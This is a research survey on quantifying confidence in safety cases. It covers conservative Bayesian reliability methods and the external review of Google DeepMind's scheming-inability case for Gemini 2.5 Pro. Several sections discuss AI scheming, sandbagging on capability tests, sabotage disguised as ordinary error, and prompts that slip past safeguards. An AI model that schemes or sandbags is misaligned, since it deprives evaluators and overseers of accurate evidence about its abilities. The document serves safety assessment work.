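R(not ok) is usually the hardest part to estimate, because the argument that might have supplied a figure is assumed to be wrong. It also depends on how "ok" is defined. Ord and colleagues use "ok" to mean that the argument is sound, so R(not ok) also covers systems that are safe even though the argument for them is unsound. If "ok" instead means that the claim is true, R(not ok) covers only systems that are worse than claimed, so it should be higher. An analyst who takes P(ok) from one definition and R(not ok) from the other will get the wrong answer.

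To estimate P(ok), Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. But retraction rates don't measure how dangerous a system is when the argument for its safety fails.

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) recommends that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. Aviation has useful records, such as the official notices that require airlines to correct faults in aircraft already in service. Frontier AI developers have a much shorter history to draw on, and most of it concerns less capable models.

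#### Backup claims

Developers can also reduce R(not ok) by preparing a second, weaker claim that would still hold if the main one were false. Strigini points out that safety analyses often already contain evidence for such claims. This evidence would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it. They should, because under the formula a lower R(not ok) reduces the chance of failure whenever the main claim is in doubt.

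Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the developer's shutdown procedure fails in at most 1 in 100 emergencies. Without a backup claim, the limit on the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.001 = 10.9%. Now suppose that, even if the developer's procedure is much worse than claimed, an outside party would switch the system off in time in at least half of emergencies. The limit becomes

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 5.9%.

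A modest backup therefore almost halves the limit, while improving the main claim from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it only to about 10.1%. The calculation treats the backup claim as certain, so any doubt about the outside party would raise the limit. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) also finds that evidence for even modest levels of safety can improve the limits during early operation.

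### Conservative Bayesian inference

The longer a system runs without failing, the less plausible a high failure rate becomes. Bayes' theorem shows how much an assessor's beliefs should change, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, and few assessors could defend one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that choosing a distribution for convenience adds unjustified assumptions. When the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can strongly affect the result.

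Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao, Littlewood, Bishop and others, avoids this. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this system never fails." Many priors fit that statement, and the analyst reports the most pessimistic result that any of them gives after updating on the test results. A theorem usually identifies the worst prior, so the analyst doesn't have to try them all.

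#### 90% confidence and 1,000 successes

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system never fails, and it then handles 1,000 demands without a failure. The assessor has said nothing about how often the system fails if it can fail at all. Call that unknown failure probability z. Before the tests, the worst value of z was 1, which gave a 10% chance of failure on the next demand. After 1,000 successes, z can't be 1, and a high value is very unlikely. A very low value fits the results but isn't dangerous. The worst value lies in between:

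| If the system can fail, it fails on | Chance of 1,000 successes | Chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 0.004% | About 5 in 100 million |
| 1 in 963 demands | 35% | About 4 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 demands | 99% | About 1 in a million |

The middle row is the worst case, and the calculation goes as follows. The probability that the system never fails, and so passes, is 0.9. The probability that it can fail but passes anyway is 0.1 × 0.354 = 0.0354. Given that it passed, the probability that it can fail is

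0.0354 / (0.9 + 0.0354) ≈ 3.8%.

Multiplying by 1 in 963 gives 0.000039, or about 4 in 100,000. The tests have reduced the limit by a factor of about 2,500. But they may be weak evidence that the system never fails, because a system that fails on 1 in 100,000 demands would almost certainly have passed them too. If the system either never fails or fails at that rate, confidence that it never fails is still only about 90%.

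This result depends on believing that the system might be perfect. The 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues also covers an assessor who is 90% confident only that the system fails on at most 1 in 2,000 demands:

| Demands without failure | Limit with 90% confidence in "at most 1 in 2,000" | Limit with 90% confidence in "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0037 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00039 |
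| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.000039 |

In the first case, the limit never falls below 1 in 2,000, however long the system runs, because the worst prior puts all of the assessor's confidence at that rate. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to defend a claim that a system will never fail than a claim that its failure rate is extremely small, at least for a simple design with formal proofs of correctness. An expert can argue that the designers may have got everything right, but would struggle more to explain why a system too complicated to be perfect should fail only once in a billion demands.

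#### Surviving a whole lifetime

The chance of failure on the next demand is less important for an aircraft than the chance that the whole fleet gets through its working life safely. If c is the confidence that a design never fails, and q is its failure probability if it can fail, the chance of surviving n independent demands is

c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't change. With 90% confidence, the chance of survival therefore can't fall below 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this may not be enough, since a regulator who approved ten such designs should expect one of them to be faulty.

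Operating experience also raises the minimum chance of survival. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a result by Strigini and Povyakalo that survival is "well above" the 90% minimum if the demands already completed make up more than a tenth of the total. At exactly a tenth, the worst case is about 93%, a fairly small improvement.

An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, but only about 1,000 before certification. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that regulators initially need confidence only that the aircraft will operate safely for the first six months, when few are flying. Safe operation in that period then supports confidence in a larger fleet in the next. An AI developer could justify a gradual release in the same way, provided that later users resemble the early ones.

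### What the method assumes, and why AI strains it

These calculations assume that the demands in testing resemble those in real use, that someone notices every failure, and that the failure probability stays the same. They also assume that demands are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't affect the chance of failure on the next. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

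For example, a developer might test a language model on 1,000 prompts that are 100 variations on each of ten scenarios. If the model handles every variation of a scenario the same way, the developer has only ten independent results. With 90% prior confidence that the model never fails, the limit is then 0.0037, almost a hundred times higher than the 0.000039 that 1,000 independent results would give.

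That prior confidence is also hard to justify for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that systems based on machine learning are structured and designed in a way that could give reasons to believe claims about them. Zhao and colleagues, who study self-driving cars, point out that these cars do fail in operation, and they extend the method to test records that contain a few failures. They suggest basing the prior on a simpler safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, because engineers may be able to verify it by conventional means. In the shutdown example, this approach might work for the off switch, but not for the staff who have to use it.

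#### Model updates

Developers often update AI systems while still collecting evidence about them. Zhao and colleagues accept the assumption of a constant failure rate as a first approximation if the changes are small or a separate safety subsystem keeps overall safety about the same. For a thoroughly retrained model, the calculation must include the assessor's beliefs about how the old and new failure rates are related. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) develops this approach for claims that one system is at least as safe as another.

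A little doubt about an update can cancel most of what the developer has learned. Suppose the old version's chance of failure has an upper limit of 0.000039, and the assessor is 95% confident that the new version is no worse. If the assessor can't say how bad the new version might be if it is worse, the new limit is about 0.05, so the 1,000 successes barely help until the new version has its own record. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) note in their safety argument templates for autonomous systems that the full effect of changing a machine-learning component can be hard to determine, and they suggest introducing changes in phases.

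#### Attackers and new uses

The probability of failure on a *random* demand is a poor guide to the risk from attackers, who choose demands that are likely to cause a failure. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. The model has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests. But once someone finds such a prompt and posts it online, every attacker can use it, and the model's failure rate against attackers may approach 100% even though the model hasn't changed.

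New uses cause a similar problem without any hostile intent. A reactor protection system has a limited job, so engineers can estimate which demands it will face and how often. Users of a general-purpose model keep finding new things to do with it, and tests based on last year's uses may not represent this year's. Koopman (2025) argues that a safety case for an autonomous system is incomplete unless it deals with misuse, deliberate abuse and departures from the intended operating environment. More tests of the same kind would not cover these cases.

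### Are worst-case priors too pessimistic?

The worst priors are implausible. Under the worst prior in the example with 1,000 successes, the system either never fails or fails on exactly 1 in 963 demands, which no engineer believes. A critic could add that a method that always assumes the worst will reject good systems, and that delaying a useful system can also lead to deaths.

Bishop and colleagues concede part of this in their 2011 paper. They call the limit based on prior beliefs alone too conservative to be useful in practice. They also accept that after a very long run of successes, most experts would eventually believe the failure rate was lower than the one they first stated. The method doesn't allow this unless the experts specify more of their beliefs at the start.

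Their remedy is to collect evidence and state more beliefs. An assessor who is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 2,000 demands starts with an upper limit of about 1 in 95 on the chance that the next demand fails, but just 50 successes lower that limit to about 1 in 1,750. Salako and Muhammad show that, as an assessor specifies more of their prior, the result approaches the one from ordinary Bayesian inference. They also stress that the assessor's beliefs are the constraints, not the worst prior, which shows what could still be true if the assessor can defend nothing more. If the answer is too pessimistic, the assessor has to state and justify a further belief about the system.

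This is a good reply for simple systems with plenty of tests. It helps less when a developer has to decide on a first release with hardly any representative evidence. The limit on the chance of failure is then close to the assessor's doubt, and any more optimistic figure would have to rest on beliefs that nobody has defended.

The method can also be too optimistic if an analyst reuses the worst prior for one question to answer another, because it may not be the worst for both. Suppose that after the 1,000 successes, an analyst wants the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 demands. Reusing the prior with a failure rate of 1 in 963 gives 3.8%. The worst prior for this question has a failure rate of about 1 in 4,000, which gives 7.3%.

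The method also doesn't protect against an overconfident assessor. It uses the worst case for everything the assessor leaves out, but it uses the stated 90% unchanged. If that figure should have been 70%, the limit after 1,000 successes would be about 0.00014, three and a half times as high. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that their earlier rules for combining confidence, such as multiplication, can often produce a figure as high as 90%. They expect people to judge the safety case as a whole instead, which makes the assessor's own calibration crucial.

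## How has confidence been assessed in safety cases for frontier AI?

If people have to judge a safety case as a whole, much depends on who judges it and how. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to review a case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found too many open defeaters to give a confidence figure. Developers tend to describe risk in words rather than numbers. Researchers also disagree about whether a safety case is the right kind of document.

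### The scheming-inability case

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It is hard to prove that a model has no such goals, so DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it had them. The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human *and* at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.
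- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth *or* the situational awareness.

The conclusion follows if both branches are true. DeepMind supported the first with published literature and its own threat modelling, and the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

An argument that the model lacks stealth or situational awareness can support much more confidence than an argument that it lacks both. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two claims are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the model lacks at least one capability. But the reviewers objected that one capability might be enough, because the model's surroundings could make up for the other, for example through information in its prompt. They recommended an argument that requires the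 model to lack both, which lowers confidence to 81% under the same assumptions. Independence is also doubtful, because both claims rely on the same kind of test.

### How the review worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's view. They then checked its scope and structure. Two reviewers looked for defeaters claim by claim, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The team also weighed the test results and built arguments against the case.

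After the first reading, the team's pooled notes already contained many of the later findings, and the reviewers could see that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more problems. The team never properly examined a few early doubts, including the worry that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when the ability may be partial. A developer with little time could therefore learn a lot from a few experienced readers working separately, although the longer review made the reviewers' doubts more precise.

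DeepMind had little involvement in the review. It clarified the top claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review does not include a reply from DeepMind. The reviewers describe their work as a first response in what could become a longer exchange.

### What the reviewers found in the argument

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already identified. For instance, DeepMind had acknowledged that it had tested very few people for comparison and that their results were noisy. The reviewers added that DeepMind had chosen one pass mark arbitrarily and had mainly tested the model without the tools and other software that might make it more capable in use.

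DeepMind said that its defeaters were important but that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted them as residual doubts. However, Assurance 2.0 requires the risk from each residual doubt to be assessed, and DeepMind had not done this. Navaie found something similar in alignment research more widely. Nine of the ten papers in the pilot study discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but in a separate audit of eight papers, scores for recording and quantifying uncertainty were close to zero.

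Vague terms were another obstacle. DeepMind's case does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If one assessor gave the top claim 90% and another gave it 60%, they might only have interpreted the claim differently.

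#### Can humans under oversight cause severe harm?

DeepMind's threshold for stealth depends on a comparison with employees. DeepMind claimed that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human to cause such harm. The reviewers expected threat modelling and examples to support this claim, but found only a short paragraph about how well companies have supervised their staff in the past.

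The reviewers offered three counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost several billion euros because of one trader's unauthorised bets. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the other two exceed it.

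The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm, but its claim as worded isn't limited to that. DeepMind would also need evidence that oversight catches sabotage better than mistakes, which seems unlikely if a saboteur can make a harmful change look like an ordinary error.

### Weak confirmation of the claims that matter

Two reviewers weighed the test results using the idea behind confirmation measures such as Good's, but decided against publishing numbers. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, and the tests overlapped. The main dispute was also about whether the tests measured the right thing, which a more precise calculation would not settle. They used five verbal grades instead, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation":

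| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate confirmation |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak confirmation |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate confirmation |
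| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak confirmation |

The grades drop to "weak" for the conclusions that matter for deployment, which concern the model's abilities in real use. Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to complete a task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the awareness tests because it is bad at using tools, even if it understands its situation well.

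Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is harder to deal with. Suppose a model without the dangerous capability always fails the test, while a model that has it and tries its best fails 5% of the time. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that a model lacks the capability would be 95% confident after seeing it fail once. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a capable model would fail on purpose. A capable model would then fail 52.5% of the time overall, and the same result would raise the assessor's confidence only to 66%. If the model sandbagged consistently, more tests of the same kind could never raise it above 67%. These numbers are invented too, but the example shows why the broader range of tests that the reviewers recommended would not be enough unless DeepMind also addressed sandbagging.

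The two reviewers found it valuable to examine the evidence from several angles, but said "the outputs were not directly useful". They recommended weighing evidence if time permits. Barrett and colleagues had a similar experience with their 2025 cyber study.

Because so many defeaters were still open, the team did not go on to estimate confidence in the top claim.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers built three counter-cases. A counter-case is an argument that a safety case fails to establish its conclusion, and it doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous.

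The first challenges DeepMind's reliance on tests. In other industries, developers support important safety claims with several kinds of evidence, such as formal analysis, design reasoning and operating experience. DeepMind used behavioural tests almost exclusively and did not argue that they were enough. The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing a system from the outside. By the calculation for settled claims given earlier, a developer would need about three billion independent tests without a failure to show such a low probability with 95% confidence.

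The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who checks the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly. The third is that testing a product is not enough without assurance about the organisation behind it. For example, developers update models frequently, and results for one version may not apply to the next.

The reviewers applied demanding standards that they considered appropriate for a deployment decision, but they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case to make one or had published it as research. If it was research, the missing hazard logs and risk targets matter much less. The criticisms of the argument itself, such as the unsupported claim about human oversight, apply in either case. The reviewers also praise DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and releasing its tests, and say that the gaps reflect the state of the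 field.

### Could a customer reuse the case?

A follow-up from August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tests whether another company could build on DeepMind's work. Barrett, Bloomfield and four others describe a fictional robot manufacturer, RobotCorp, that wants to use an agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write product code. Its robots work alongside people, so bad code could injure someone.

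RobotCorp could make little use of DeepMind's case. DeepMind had assumed its own oversight, which customers don't get when they buy access to the model. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, far less than the $1 billion the reviewers counted as severe harm, and the earlier defeaters were still unresolved. The team therefore added controls to monitor the agent's code and limit the damage it could do. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in the controls.

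The new case lists 18 defeaters, most with a status and a severity. One is that nobody had derived the target of a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm or assessed confidence in meeting it. The team considered the case "too immature" for a confidence figure, and had no evidence yet that the new controls worked. For an earlier version, they showed that the top claim would follow if the assumptions and side-claims were true, the evidence was satisfactory and the developers had dealt with the defeaters. This is a useful check on the logic, but it doesn't show how likely any of those conditions are to hold.

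#### Testing the decision-maker's understanding

The follow-up is mainly about whether the person who approves a system understands what they are approving. Developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write documents, so a coherent safety case no longer shows that anyone understands it. The team proposes that decision-makers show that they understand the decision, how they have framed it, the system in its setting and the safety argument. For each, they would have to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise.

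The team wrote tests of these abilities, but nobody has taken them yet. They suspect prediction will be especially important, and it is also the easiest ability to score. For example, an executive could estimate how likely a control is to catch a planted fault and find out the same day whether it did. But a good result would not make the safety case stronger, because someone who understands a case well may see that it fails.

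### How developers state their own confidence

The abstract of DeepMind's paper on the case expresses confidence in words, describing the model as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. The top claim is unqualified and says that the model "could not" cause severe harm. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could become dangerous without further safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, a summary of the model and its test results, reports that an experimental version did not reach an "alert threshold", a warning level below the Critical Capability Levels. This test result does not show how confident DeepMind is that the model is safe.

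Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the speaker summarizes the first report's conclusion with a verbal grade of "very low" risk. Reviewers disagreed with some details but accepted this conclusion. Anthropic has since committed to similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

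A reviewer's written disagreements can serve much the same purpose as defeaters if the developer answers them. Agreement on a phrase like "very low" is less informative, because one reviewer may mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million. The phrase also describes the size of the risk, not how confident anyone is in that assessment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a qualitative standard. OpenAI will not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management decides, with oversight from a board committee. The standard leaves them to decide how small the risk must be and how sure of that they need to be.

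More recently, OpenAI has adopted the language of safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It also covers investigations of misalignment incidents, which could be a good source of defeaters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

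None of these statements is a probability, so nobody can check their calibration directly. Developers could fix this with little extra work by stating the range of probabilities they mean by "very low" or "almost certainly".

### Do AI safety cases neglect established practice?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, accuse researchers who write safety cases for frontier AI of using the term without the methods. Feakins and colleagues argue that the record of safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which these researchers often cite as justification, is irrelevant if AI developers leave out the practices behind it.

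Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. Developers train a model, test it and then argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, engineers make a system safe through decisions at every stage of development, and tests are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to cover the whole life of a system, from the choice of training data to its retirement. They sketch one in GSN, with separate controls for development, deployment and the period afterwards. OpenAI's plan to require documentation during training would partly meet this goal.

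They also find technical faults. In the cyber-misuse template behind the shutdown example, a claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain the connection. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found the same fault in it. Without that argument, an assessor can't judge how much confidence in the claim a test result justifies.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* argues nearly the opposite, that classical methods are not enough for AI. Traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and predictable behaviour, but developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it. A company that uses someone else's model may not control when the model changes. The paper still uses claims, arguments and evidence, but relies more on statistics and on comparisons with existing systems.

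The two positions are compatible on many points. Feakins and colleagues recommend keeping a safety case up to date, which matters even more if developers discover capabilities late. They also accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for frontier AI. One difficulty is that if the severity of human extinction is effectively infinite, so is the risk, however small the probability. Users of Assurance 2.0 could then never accept a doubt about extinction as residual.

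Established practice also varies. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to review safety cases alongside "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, because authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. But the reviewers of DeepMind's case, who also come partly from traditional safety engineering, recommend counter-cases, which have a similar purpose.

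### Risk reports instead of safety cases

A more basic objection is that developers should not make safety cases the focus of what they publish. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, proposes a report that collects the significant evidence for and against catastrophic risk at a company. It would cover safety incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and risks that the company can't rule out, but wouldn't have to state how high the risk is. Outside experts without a financial interest would check the report and anything the company had removed before publication.

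The main argument is that people who write a safety case have to argue that a model is safe, which makes them less likely to look for evidence that it isn't. The pressure to argue for safety is worse if the company would probably go ahead even without a good safety case. One reader doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its writers discuss extreme dangers much more than they already do. Redwood Research concedes that companies could also pressure people who write risk reports, but thinks it helps to ask explicitly for the strongest arguments on both sides.

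The strongest argument for safety cases is that they require developers to show that a system is safe, so missing evidence counts against deployment. A risk report that finds "no compelling evidence" of danger may sound like permission to deploy, even if nobody looked very hard. Redwood Research agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that criticism of these would be enough to stop a deployment.

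Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, the objection applies to how AI developers write safety cases, not to safety cases in general.

The review of DeepMind's case gives both sides some support. DeepMind found half of the listed defeaters itself, which shows that people can look for evidence against their own safety case. But it left those defeaters unresolved and still concluded that the model was safe, much as Redwood Research would predict. The outside reviewers could identify the weak steps because DeepMind had set out its claims one by one, and this would be harder with a report that only collected evidence. Redwood Research suggests including a safety case in the risk report and criticising it there, which would preserve this advantage. It would also give assessors definite claims to attach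 probabilities to, whereas nobody can score a report that makes no claim about the level of risk.
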